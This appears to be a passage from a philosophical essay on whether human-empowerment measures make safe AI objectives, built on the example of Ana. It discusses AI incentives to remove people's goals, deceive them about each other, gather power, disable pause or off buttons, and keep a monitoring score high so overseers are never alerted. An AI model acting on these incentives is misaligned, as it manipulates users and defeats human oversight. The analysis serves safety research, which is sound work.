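The obvious fix is to let the measure take some account of what Ana wants. The plain sum is odd anyway, since it would give seeing friends and counting the planks in the jetty the same weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between their own approach and assistance games, in which an AI starts out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually learns them. The AI would replace the sum over possible goals with an expected value, weighting each goal by how likely it currently thinks she is to have it. By adjusting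 how fast the AI learns and unlearns these likelihoods, a designer could choose anything between an AI that purely empowers people and one that purely assists them.

Suppose Ana's outings sometimes fall through, so she has a 0.9 chance of reaching each of the three, while staying in never fails. She has wanted the four equally often, so each goal has a weight of a quarter. Each outing has a C² of 0.81 and staying in has a C² of 1, so the average is (3 × 0.81 + 1) / 4, or about 0.86. Now the AI removes her desire for the outings. Once its estimate of her goals reflects the change, all the weight is on staying in and the average rises to 1. The AI could also have raised the average to 1 by making every outing perfectly reliable, but that would be harder because it would have to fix the buses.

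The gain is larger when Ana has fewer options. If she could only stay in, her score would rise from 0.25 to 1, as it did under Kreps's formula. The weighted score is an average of values between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1 however many things she can do, and having many options no longer raises it by itself. It measures how reliably she would get what she probably wants.

Slower learning reduces the AI's incentive to remove Ana's goals but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the AI always keeps half the weight spread evenly over the four goals and lets the other half follow what Ana wants. In the example with unreliable outings, removing her goals then raises her score from 0.86 to 0.93, half the gain from before. The gain disappears only when none of the weight follows what she wants.

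Fixing the weights based on what Ana wanted before the AI arrived would remove the gain, but goal removal still wouldn't count as a loss. Each C is what she would achieve if she had the goal, so her score would be 0.86 before and after. The weights also wouldn't change if she took up the piano by her own choice.

An AI that ignores the goals Ana actually has loses nothing by removing them, while one that tracks them gains by removing the difficult ones, because she is easier to serve if she wants only what is easy to get. Mixing the two approaches still rewards the AI for removing difficult goals, though by less. A rule limiting how an AI may change people's desires would help, but it would have to be added to the measure, because neither the axioms nor the weights provide it.

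Heitzig and Potham also suggest using human power as a constraint on some other aim, which can combine the two sides of the dilemma. In one version, the AI would learn the goals of the person it works for and help her achieve them, as long as expected long-term human power stayed at least as high as if today's level continued. Removing goals makes helping her easier and leaves her power unchanged, but losing her drive would violate the constraint if the world model was good enough to represent the loss.

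Tracking goals is not always worse than ignoring them. An AI that tracked Ana's goals could at least find out, on evenings when she stays in, that she intends to see her friends. It needs to know this to recognise loss of drive, but the same knowledge would give it a reason to remove the wish.

### Incentives the authors concede

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other, which is the incentive closest to Ana's case. The 2025 supplement gives an example in which two people can each cooperate or defect, and each cares only about reaching their own goal. If both cooperate, each has a three in four chance of success. If both defect, each has a one in six chance. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one in three chance.

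Someone who expects the other to defect does best by cooperating, since a third is better than a sixth. So the AI persuades both of them that the other is about to defect. Both cooperate, and both do better than they expected. Under the paper's formula, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total that the AI tries to keep low is 10 when one defects, the other cooperates and both correctly expect this, but about 3.6 when the AI deceives them both. The paper proposes to discourage this by penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI itself predicts. That penalty wouldn't discourage the AI from changing people's goals, since after goal removal Ana can be right about everyone, including herself.

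The AI might also become more powerful than the people it serves. In another example, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls some aspect of the world. It gives people the switches whose labels they can read, then moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would take time without giving anyone more power. After a few boxes, it controls more of the world than the people do.

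The AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because they would be less powerful without its help. If it estimated that its help was very useful, or that people would press pause often, it might disable the pause button too. For someone who would be a tenth less powerful while the AI was paused, it would keep the button working only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in eleven. This matters if the AI has already changed people's goals, because to object they would need both a working button and a wish to press it.

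Other effects include shifting power from one person to another and from one period to another. The authors say that these things happen only when they increase human power as the AI measures it, so it isn't clear whether they are undesirable. This is too generous to the measure, because we don't know whether it captures everything that matters about human power.

Both papers still call for a "thorough, independent red-teaming" of the whole approach, meaning that outsiders should try to make it fail. A particular concern in both is that an AI might come to rely on convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour, and the later paper adds convenient sets of goals. An AI that went on believing Ana was as energetic as ever would be relying on such a model of her behaviour.

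### Tests and follow-ups

The experimental evidence is limited. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid world where a locked door kept a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that an AI can learn to be useful without guessing what someone wants, at least when her possible goals are squares on a grid. The experiment couldn't have produced Ana's problem, because the person had no moods and the robot couldn't affect her motives. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing in large environments with real people.

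Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) later compared measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They define goal revelation as how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can't exceed channel capacity. However, high channel capacity doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, nor does high goal revelation guarantee high individual power.

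In one of their examples, a person has four goals and three moves, and the AI can either help her with the goals or turn on a board of seven unrelated switches. The board gives her 9 bits of channel capacity and the help gives her only 3.70, so an AI that maximised capacity would choose the board, and she couldn't achieve any of her goals. Revelation has a different fault. If someone rerouted the buses so that Ana ended up at the boatyard whenever she set out for her friends, and at the library whenever she set out for the boatyard, an observer could still work out where she had wanted to go, even though she never got there.

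These results support measuring whether people achieve their goals, as individual power does. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. They also mention a companion manuscript on how an AI with an attainment objective could game the choice of its own goal list.

They also propose using records of people's interactions with a deployed AI to monitor how much power its users retain. Their formula uses how often someone achieves the goal she is pursuing and how many of the listed goals a typical interaction happens to satisfy. For Ana, it gives 2 bits before the intervention. After loss of drive, if she still wants each of the four evenings equally often, she gets what she wants 32.5% of the time, and the formula gives about 0.02 bits. That drop would be a clear warning, but detecting it requires a record of what she wanted each evening.

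The formula would still return 2 bits for Ana's evenings after goal removal, because she pursues the chair every evening and gets it every time. The theorem behind the formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the goals on the list are equally likely. A monitor that didn't check this assumption would give her the maximum score.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a different measure of empowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. This is a good argument for adding up power over everyone affected, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does.

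Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment from how people actually behave, rather than taking the maximum over every way they could behave. By that measure, Ana would start with 2 bits, because she divides her evenings equally among four activities. She would have about 0.42 bits after loss of drive and none after goal removal. The score therefore reflects the removal of her goals, but it would also be zero for a neighbour who had decided on her own, years ago, that she liked staying in.

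## The view that what people actually do must count

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum admits that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if nobody ever used them and people slept all their lives. She says it would seem odd to call a society good for giving people lots of capabilities if they never did anything at all. An AI that settled everyone in a comfortable chair and kept four kinds of evening open to each of them would have built something close to that society, and it would have met any target that counts only options.

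Nussbaum still wants governments to aim at capabilities and leave functionings to the people concerned. One reason is that options are freedoms, and freedom has value in itself, beyond the best use anyone could make of it. Another is respect for people's different religious and secular views about how to live. Promoting health itself overrides some of their choices, while promoting the capability for health respects them. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum treats this focus on freedom over achievement as essential to every capability theory.

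She allows few exceptions. A government may require children to do some things, such as go to school, because this is necessary for them to have capabilities as adults. It must also treat everyone with respect, and may not make this optional. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, which they can pay back to be treated with respect or keep and be humiliated, and she finds this unacceptable.

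The concession covers less than it seems to. Nussbaum's sleepers do nothing at all, but Ana sits in her chair, which is also a functioning, so only three of her four capabilities are idle. To object on Ana's behalf, one has to say that it matters which capabilities a person uses, or how many.

### Counting achievements

Some writers do hold that what people actually do must count. Nussbaum mentions the philosopher Richard Arneson, who has defended policies under which the government would make people take up healthy lifestyles. She and Sen disagree with him because they value choice. An AI with a target like Arneson's would have a list of things that are good for people to do. If seeing friends was on the list, the AI would count removing someone's desire to see friends as a loss.

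Tengland (2019), in *Health and capabilities*, reaches a similar position from the concept of health. He argues that nobody can live a recognisably human life unless some capabilities become functionings, and that health is one of them. It isn't enough that people could become healthy if they wished. He includes basic motivation in health because people wouldn't act at all without it, and he gives wanting to get up in the morning and go about things as an example of general motivation. Together, these claims imply that a person must actually have motivation, however many options she has. They plausibly count against loss of drive, but they count against goal removal only if it reduces Ana's interest in things generally, since a woman who gets up every morning looking forward to her chair has motivation of a sort.

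In *Development, Capabilities, and Freedom* (2002), the economist Marc Fleurbaey objects more generally to judging people's situations by their capabilities alone, because this leaves out how they actually fare. He would judge their situations by what they achieve, counting their freedom as part of that.

Sen's refined functionings describe what a person does together with the set of options she chose it from. Before the AI intervened, Ana's week contained an evening with friends chosen from four options, an evening on the boat chosen from four, and so on. After goal removal, it contains only evenings in the chair, still chosen from four. If the AI had instead sold the boat and stopped the buses, she would be spending evenings in the chair with fewer options. A target built on refined functionings can therefore register both kinds of change, which neither a list of options nor a diary of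 evenings can do alone. But somebody still has to decide whether an evening with friends is worth more than an evening in the chair when each is chosen from four options, and Ana would now say that it isn't.

### The information in what Ana really does

There is a way to count what people do without such a list. Channel capacity is a maximum over every pattern of behaviour open to a person. If we drop the maximum, we get the information that her actions do carry, I(A; S′), given how often she really takes each one. For Ana, whose choices always succeed, this is just the uncertainty about which evening she will choose:

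I(A; S′) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Suppose the AI removes nearly all of Ana's interest in going out, so that she stays in on 97% of evenings and does each of the other three things on 1%. An observer who learns that she stayed in gains only about 0.04 bits, because he expected it. If he learns that she worked on the boat, he gains about 6.64 bits, but this happens only three or four times a year. The average is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. It was 2 bits before the AI changed her desires, and her channel capacity is still 2 bits.

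In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the capacity "potential empowerment" and the information that behaviour actually carries "effective empowerment". In their example, a hiker who stays on a summit with many trails down is in control, and exerts control by walking down one of them. Ana is like the hiker who stays on the summit, because she has control but does not exert it. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), potential empowerment is a measure of a state, while effective empowerment is a measure of a set of policies, or ways of behaving, that start from that state.

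The name "effective empowerment" is used for two measures that give different results for Ana. Ji and colleagues define theirs for an artificial agent with a set of skills and assume that it uses each skill equally often. If we treat Ana's four kinds of evening as her skills, she keeps her 2 bits after goal removal, even though she neglects three of them. After loss of drive, she would have about 0.15 bits if she managed an outing one time in ten. This version behaves much like Heitzig and Potham's measure, which also depends on how well she would do if she pursued each goal.

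*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the person's own behaviour. Its measure is

effective empowerment = the average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is what the person does then, s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ discounts the future. The paper specifies that the information comes from the policies that the person and the assistant really follow, and contrasts this with earlier work that used the best policy available. The choice is partly practical, since an assistant can observe how someone behaves but not how she would behave under some cleverer policy. Like that of Yang and colleagues, this measure counts goal removal as a loss.

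The paper also proves a link between the measure and people's rewards. The proof assumes that the rewards a person might care about are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that any state can be reached. Over a long enough horizon, the square root of a person's effective empowerment is then at most a constant times the average reward she obtains. A high score therefore guarantees a certain amount of reward, but reward can be high or low when the score is low. For example, someone with one simple wish can score zero and get everything he wants.

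### What assistants trained on it have done

The experiments show that assistants can be useful when they maximise this quantity. In a grid world from an earlier study by Du and colleagues, a simulated person had to reach a goal past obstacles that the assistant could move. With two obstacles, the new assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more obstacles, up to ten, it earned much higher rewards than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

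In Overcooked, a cooking game, the assistant worked with a simulated cook trained by imitation, and none of the experiments involved real people. On three kitchen layouts the assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, against 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for a random assistant. In one kitchen it learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although another pot was nearly full. It did this because its objective was to make the cook's actions matter.

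Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They asked how much the next token a programmer types, meaning a word or piece of one, affects the text that follows. This quantity can't exceed the uncertainty about the token, so a programmer has little empowerment while typing something predictable. They trained an assistant to complete code for as long as it was predictable to a language model, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer.

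In a double-blind study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained on ordinary completions. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

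Yang and colleagues illustrate their measure with two agents locked in separate rooms. They write that the agent with a key has higher effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. This example fits channel capacity better than their own formula, under which a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

One of their results still favours the measure. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, those that guessed the user's goal and pursued it left the bystander less empowered in 96% of the layouts, compared with 27% for those that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistants froze the bystander because they treated his movements as interference with the user's goal.

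*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, averaging over the states that an agent meets under its own policy. None of these studies gave an assistant a way to change a person's moods or wishes. They show that the measure can guide an assistant that moves boxes or finishes lines of code, but not what an assistant would do if the person were the easiest thing to change.

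### A hermit and a boatbuilder

Suppose a man on Ana's street thought for years about how he wanted to live and chose solitude. He stays at home on 97% of evenings, and about once a season he visits a friend, goes out on the water or attends a class. His figures are the same as Ana's, so his score is too.

| | Friends | Boat | Study | Chair | Information in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
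| Ana with almost no interest in going out | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 0.24 bits |
| The hermit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 0.24 bits |
| A woman who falls in love with boatbuilding | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.85 bits |
| Ana, nagged out of the house on half her evenings | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 1.79 bits |
| Ana, made to choose at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |

Refined functionings don't separate the hermit from Ana either, since both stay in with four options available. Nussbaum's reason for preferring capabilities fully applies to the hermit. He has a view of the good life, and an AI whose target scored him at 0.24 bits would have a reason to get him out of the house.

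The boatbuilder shows that the problem also arises for active people. She divided her evenings as Ana did until she discovered what she most wanted to do, and then her score in bits fell by more than half. If she had spent 97% of her evenings on boats, she would have scored the same as someone who spent as many in a chair. The measure rewards variety, not the achievements that Arneson and Fleurbaey want to count. An AI would need a list of good activities to prefer the boatyard to the chair, and the measure was supposed to avoid the need for one.

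The point is clearer in Ellis and colleagues' version, which treats predictable actions as the ones a person can hand over. This is right for boilerplate code, which most programmers are glad not to type. But a father who reads to his daughter every night is just as predictable, and he wouldn't want an AI to take over. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises a related worry. Having a child leaves a couple with far fewer holidays to choose from, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

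### How to raise Ana's score without helping her

An AI that maximised the information in Ana's actions would have a reason not to remove her goals, because that would lower the information. It would also have a reason to change her behaviour whenever that information was below its maximum, whatever the reason. Suppose she has come to prefer staying in her chair, whether or not the AI caused this. The AI could send reminders, ring her friends and pester her until she went out on half her evenings. The information in her actions would rise from near zero to 1.79 bits, even though she wanted none of the outings.

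If the AI carried her to the boatyard, the outcome would no longer depend on anything she did, so her actions would carry no more information than before. A threat can raise the score because she does the moving herself. Suppose the AI picks an activity at random each evening and turns off the heating unless she does it. She takes the bus or opens her books as instructed, and her actions carry the full 2 bits, provided that the model's description of the situation leaves out the instruction. If the description includes it, her behaviour is perfectly predictable and the score is zero. The measure would therefore distinguish an obedient woman from an independent one only if the instruction were recorded.

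The AI could also alter her brain so that at six o'clock she picks one of the four activities at random. This gives 2 bits, the most that any way of living could give her. The score would be the same even if she found herself sanding a hull while wishing she were in her chair.

Choosing each option equally often doesn't always give the maximum. When the bus to her friends fails half the time and leaves her in the chair, her actions carry the most information about where she ends up if she sets out for her friends on only about 15% of evenings, goes to the boat and to her books on about 31% each, and stays in the chair on the rest. This gives 1.70 bits, against 1.66 if she tries each of the four equally often. The gain is small, but the AI gets it by having her see less of her friends because the bus is unreliable.

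Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain why random choice does so well by splitting the information in a person's actions into two parts. The first, goal revelation, is how much an observer can learn about her goal from the outcomes, and the second is whatever her goal doesn't explain, such as noise or whim. Before the AI intervened, if Ana did whatever she wanted each evening, her 2 bits were all of the first kind. If she wants only the chair and random events in her brain send her elsewhere, they are all of the second. A person who reliably does what her goal requires adds nothing to the second part, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising the total and pursuing a goal "opposite activities". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude drafted the paper and did its derivations under one author's direction, but this split is a standard identity in information theory and easy to check.

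Counting only the first part would stop the AI from gaining by making Ana choose at random. It wouldn't help the hermit, whose goal varies so little that pursuing it reveals almost nothing. It also wouldn't stop the AI from giving Ana new goals at random every evening. If she sincerely wanted whatever the AI picked, she would reveal 2 bits about her goals and reach every one of them.

Defining empowerment without reference to behaviour has the same advantage as defining freedom without reference to desire, as Berlin did. An AI that maximises channel capacity gains nothing by changing how often Ana does things, because channel capacity is a maximum over all the frequencies with which she could do them. If we drop the maximum and use her actual frequencies, the AI can gain by changing them.

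### Who decides that an evening is wasted

A target that includes achievements also invites the objection that the AI would be running people's lives. Ian Carter, whose defence of unused options appeared earlier, discusses this in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014). He finds that supporters of the approach lean towards counting capabilities because they dislike paternalism, but towards counting functionings because they dislike fetishism, meaning a reverence for opportunities that do nobody any good. He argues that the only way to avoid paternalism entirely is to value freedom regardless of what it is a freedom to do. Ana's three unused evenings would then keep their value, which brings back the problem of an AI that varnishes her boat for forty years.

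In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), Rutger Claassen doubts that Nussbaum's exceptions would stay rare. He argues that a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting some functionings, and that some of the reasons for promoting them tend to extend to others. If Ana's friends will stop calling because she never visits, the AI has a reason to get her out of the house now so that she still has friends in ten years. The same reasoning applies to exercise, sleep, her studies and the boat, so the AI would soon fill her week. Claassen thinks that how far a theory promotes functionings depends largely on how many capabilities it lists, how much of each it guarantees, and what it says about people who lose capabilities through their own choices.

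Defenders of achievement can reply that the objection is meant to protect people's choices, but after goal removal Ana's evenings reflect a choice the AI made. A doctor who stops lecturing a smoker respects the smoker's decision, but an AI that has removed Ana's interest in her friends isn't respecting any decision of hers by not urging her to visit them. This reply seems right, but it justifies undoing the change to Ana, not nagging the hermit. To apply it, the AI has to be able to tell cases like Ana's from cases like the hermit's.

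They can also keep the list of required functionings very short. If it contained only Tengland's basic motivation, the AI would have no grounds for counting anyone's outings, and both the boatbuilder and the hermit, who gets up every morning with plans for the day, would pass easily. Claassen's worry about expansion would be weaker but would remain, because people disagree about how much motivation is enough. But an AI could still remove Ana's wish to see her friends as long as it left her keen on something.

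### An alarm instead of a target

The most promising reply is to stop using achievement as a target and treat a fall in it as a warning. Nussbaum herself takes Gujarat's high rate of political participation as evidence that people there have political capabilities, though she notes that a person who can vote may choose not to. One abstention is very weak evidence of a lost capability, but if turnout in a town fell from 70% to 5% after somebody put something in the water, nobody would accept that people had simply lost interest.

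Used this way, the figure of 0.24 bits is a reason to find out what happened. It doesn't rely on a list of good activities or imply that staying in is bad. If a visitor finds that the person really is a hermit, the visitor goes home, and the check has taken only one conversation.

The alarm's usefulness depends on how common hermits are compared with victims. Suppose that 2% of people withdraw from most of their activities each year for reasons of their own. Among 1,000 users of an AI, that is 20 people. If the AI removes the goals of one in ten of the other users, 98 more people withdraw, and about 83% of the alarms point to real cases. If it removes the goals of only one in a thousand, about one more person withdraws, and investigators would have to visit about 20 hermits to find one victim. Comparing users with people who don't use the AI would reveal the problem at once at the higher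 rate, but would almost certainly miss it at the lower one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using their own monitoring formula as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. But keeping the two separate is hard, because if alarms lead people to pause the AI, an AI that wants to keep working has a reason to prevent them, even if nobody ever trained it on the score. It could remove Ana's interest in everything but the chair and leave her with a habit of going out three evenings in four, which would keep her score at 2 bits, so no one would call.

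Even when the alarm works, it only prompts someone to visit. The visitor finds Ana as contented as the hermit he met a week earlier, and he could tell them apart only by asking how each came to want to stay in.

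## The view that the formation of desires must be protected

Ana and the hermit would give the visitor different answers. The hermit chose his way of life. On Monday, Ana wanted to see her friends, and by Tuesday an AI had changed her brain so that she no longer did. On another view, the only thing that went wrong is that the AI removed her desire in this way.

### Sour grapes within reach

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the trouble with an adaptive preference is how it arises. The fox who can't reach the grapes comes to think they are sour because he needs to feel less frustrated, and he neither chooses this change nor notices what causes it. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. She may end up as content as the fox, but she chose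 to change her desires.

Elster also offers a practical test. If someone wants to do a thing and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped her desire. Ana passes, because she wants the chair, could go out instead, and knows when the bus leaves. Elster had in mind people whose desires adapt after their options shrink. Here the AI reduced the desires directly, and by keeping every option open it ensures that the people it changes will pass his test.

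Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, comes closer to Ana's case in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He describes three dimensions of power: winning an open dispute, keeping a dispute off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they have no complaint to raise. To show that somebody holds power over people who don't complain, Lukes has to say what they would otherwise have wanted. One of his examples is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, waited until 1962. Without East Chicago as a comparison, people in Gary might have seemed satisfied.

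Elster found that Lukes's account could mean either that rulers deliberately produce the wishes that suit them or that people resign themselves without being prompted, which suits the rulers just as well. Similarly, an AI might remove Ana's goals because it gains by doing so or as a side effect of something else.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz says that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. This requires the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Raz adds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and distorts the way she forms preferences and adopts goals. Loss of drive damages Ana's mental abilities, and locking her front door would narrow her options. Goal removal need not do either, but it violates her independence,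 and Dorsey's argument is compatible with counting that as a fault. Judged by these three conditions, the hermit and her brother Leo have lost nothing.

Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn's explanation is that adaptation depends on hidden influence, and a person hasn't decided on a preference for herself if its cause works only while she is unaware of it. The fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach. Character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires, doesn't depend on being unaware of the cause, so it doesn't undermine autonomy in this way.

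Colburn's condition covers an AI that turns Ana against her friends by repeating only their unkind remarks, because she would discount the remarks if she knew how it had picked them. It fits goal removal less well. If the AI used a drug to remove her goals, it could tell her exactly what it had done and her new preference would remain. Taken literally, the condition therefore permits the drug but rules out the selective reporting, which is a subtler kind of interference. A defender can fall back on the idea behind the condition, that Ana didn't decide on this preference for herself, but then it doesn't matter whether the AI is open about its influence.

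### The cafeteria

Nudges are a mild form of the problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, define a nudge as something that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that a nudge hardly affects which alternatives people can choose. But they argue that when it works by some means other than rational persuasion, people have less control over their own evaluations, and their choices partly reflect the tactics of whoever arranged the choice.

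Hausman and Welch give the example of a government that flashes a subliminal message on television telling people to brush their teeth. They think that such messages, if they worked, might threaten liberty in a broad sense more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because people would find the messages harder to notice and resist. A fined driver loses money, and can resent the fine and vote against it.

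Most nudges, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, stop working when the arrangement changes, unlike goal removal. But it is unclear what critics of nudges would count as an uninfluenced choice, because the cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Even if she chooses at random, some people will eat more cake than they otherwise would have.

### Charging the AI for changing people's tastes

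A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article for someone, has the same incentive as Ana's AI. It can increase long-run engagement, such as clicks, by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalizing the system for doing this.

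Their method first trains a model on people's past choices to predict how their tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet released. It then compares this prediction with changes that the designers regard as safe. One reference point is the user's tastes at the start. Another is the tastes she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random, which the paper treats as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The system then maximises

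engagement by her current tastes + ν₁ × engagement by her initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement by her tastes under random recommendations

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference points count. The experiment gave all three terms equal weight. Without the extra terms, a system trained for the long run scored 7.49 by the tastes it had produced, −0.08 by the users' initial tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. In other words, it had made people enjoy things that they would otherwise have mildly disliked. With the extra terms, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Carroll and colleagues call the cost in engagement slight, although it is nearly 30%. All the users were simulated, and the experimenters chose a setting in which manipulation would pay.

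We can try the method on Ana. Suppose again that each of her three outings succeeds nine times in ten, that staying in never fails, and that an evening counts as 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 if she doesn't. If the AI leaves her alone, she averages 0.925. Besides goal removal, consider an AI that teaches her the piano so well that she now wants to play on the evenings when she used to want to study. The piano is in her living room, so she can always play when she wants to.

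| | By the desires she has now | By the desires she had before |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Goal removal | 1 | 0.25 |
| Piano lessons | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Let w be the weight on her earlier desires. The AI gains 0.075 − 0.675w by removing her goals and 0.025 − 0.225w by teaching her the piano. Both the benefit and the penalty are three times as large for removing her goals, so the AI gains from both changes when w is below one ninth and from neither when it is above. In this example, no weight makes the AI teach her the piano but leave her goals alone. If she came to love the piano far more than she had ever loved studying, the lessons might be worth their penalty, but the same would be true of the chair if she came to love it that much.

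### Taking away the gain

The alternative to a penalty is to make sure the AI gains nothing from changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples. An ordinary recommender can earn clicks by two causal paths. It can show people what they like, or it can change what they like and then show them that. They propose rewarding the AI only for what it achieves by the first path.

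To do this, the designers choose a default way for the AI to act and predict how the person's preferences would develop under it. They then score everything the AI does by those predicted preferences. If an AI aims to satisfy Ana's desires and the default is to leave them alone, goal removal earns it 0.25 an evening, because it is still scored as though she wants to go out.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent trained in the new way evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

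Suppose the AI has no reason to remove Ana's goals but does so by accident while doing something else. Its next decisions will start from the Ana who wants the chair, just as the agent's start from an empty path, so it will make the chair more comfortable. It will have no reason to restore her wish to see her friends.

The larger gap is that an agent can still change people's preferences as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their agent has no incentive to control preferences, which is different from trying not to affect them. They therefore require the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Preferences weren't stable in their recommender simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article, and where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences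 without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some.

Suppose the AI aims at Ana's mood, and a drug lifts her mood directly while also flattening her interest in everything but the chair. The designers have marked her motives as delicate, but the drug's benefit doesn't depend on the change in her motives, so the AI still counts all of it and prescribes the drug. The designers could mark her mood as delicate too, but then the AI would have no reason to cheer her up by any means, including the one in the comparison case that leaves her evenings as they were.

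### Eight ways to score a person who changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which version of a person an AI should serve as her preferences change. Their model includes both the ordinary state of the world and the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

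In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing, which scores -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it has a positive total by the third showing and never stops showing him the theories. Scoring everything by Bob's first reward function would prevent this if he started out sceptical. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist and later became sceptical, the same rule would have the AI convert him back.

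An AI that serves a person's original desires can also make that person miserable later. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

The paper compares eight objectives and concludes that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. With the figures above, the objectives give these results for Ana.

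| Objective | Goal removal | Piano lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Score each evening by her desires at the time | pays | pays |
| Score everything by the desires she ends up with | pays | pays |
| Score everything by the desires she started with | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
| Score by the desires she would have had without the AI | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
| Satisfy her current desires, but never alter their natural course | not allowed | not allowed |
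| Plan only one evening ahead, if changes take effect the next day | no gain | no gain |
| Score by a set of desires that the designer considers correct | depends on the designer | depends on the designer |
| Act only if all her possible selves prefer it to doing nothing | not allowed | not allowed |

A designer can treat the two cases differently only by deciding which desires are correct, for example that Ana ought to want music and company. An AI with that objective would run her life according to someone else's idea of how she should live.

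The authors propose the last objective themselves and describe it as the only one of the eight that never leaves any of a person's selves worse off than if the system didn't exist. It is even more cautious than it looks, because the selves with a veto include every one that the AI could bring about, whether or not it ever does. Since the AI could turn Ana into a woman who wants only her chair, that possible self already has a veto. If Ana ends up in the chair whenever an outing falls through, mending the buses would mean fewer evenings there, so that self would veto the repairs.

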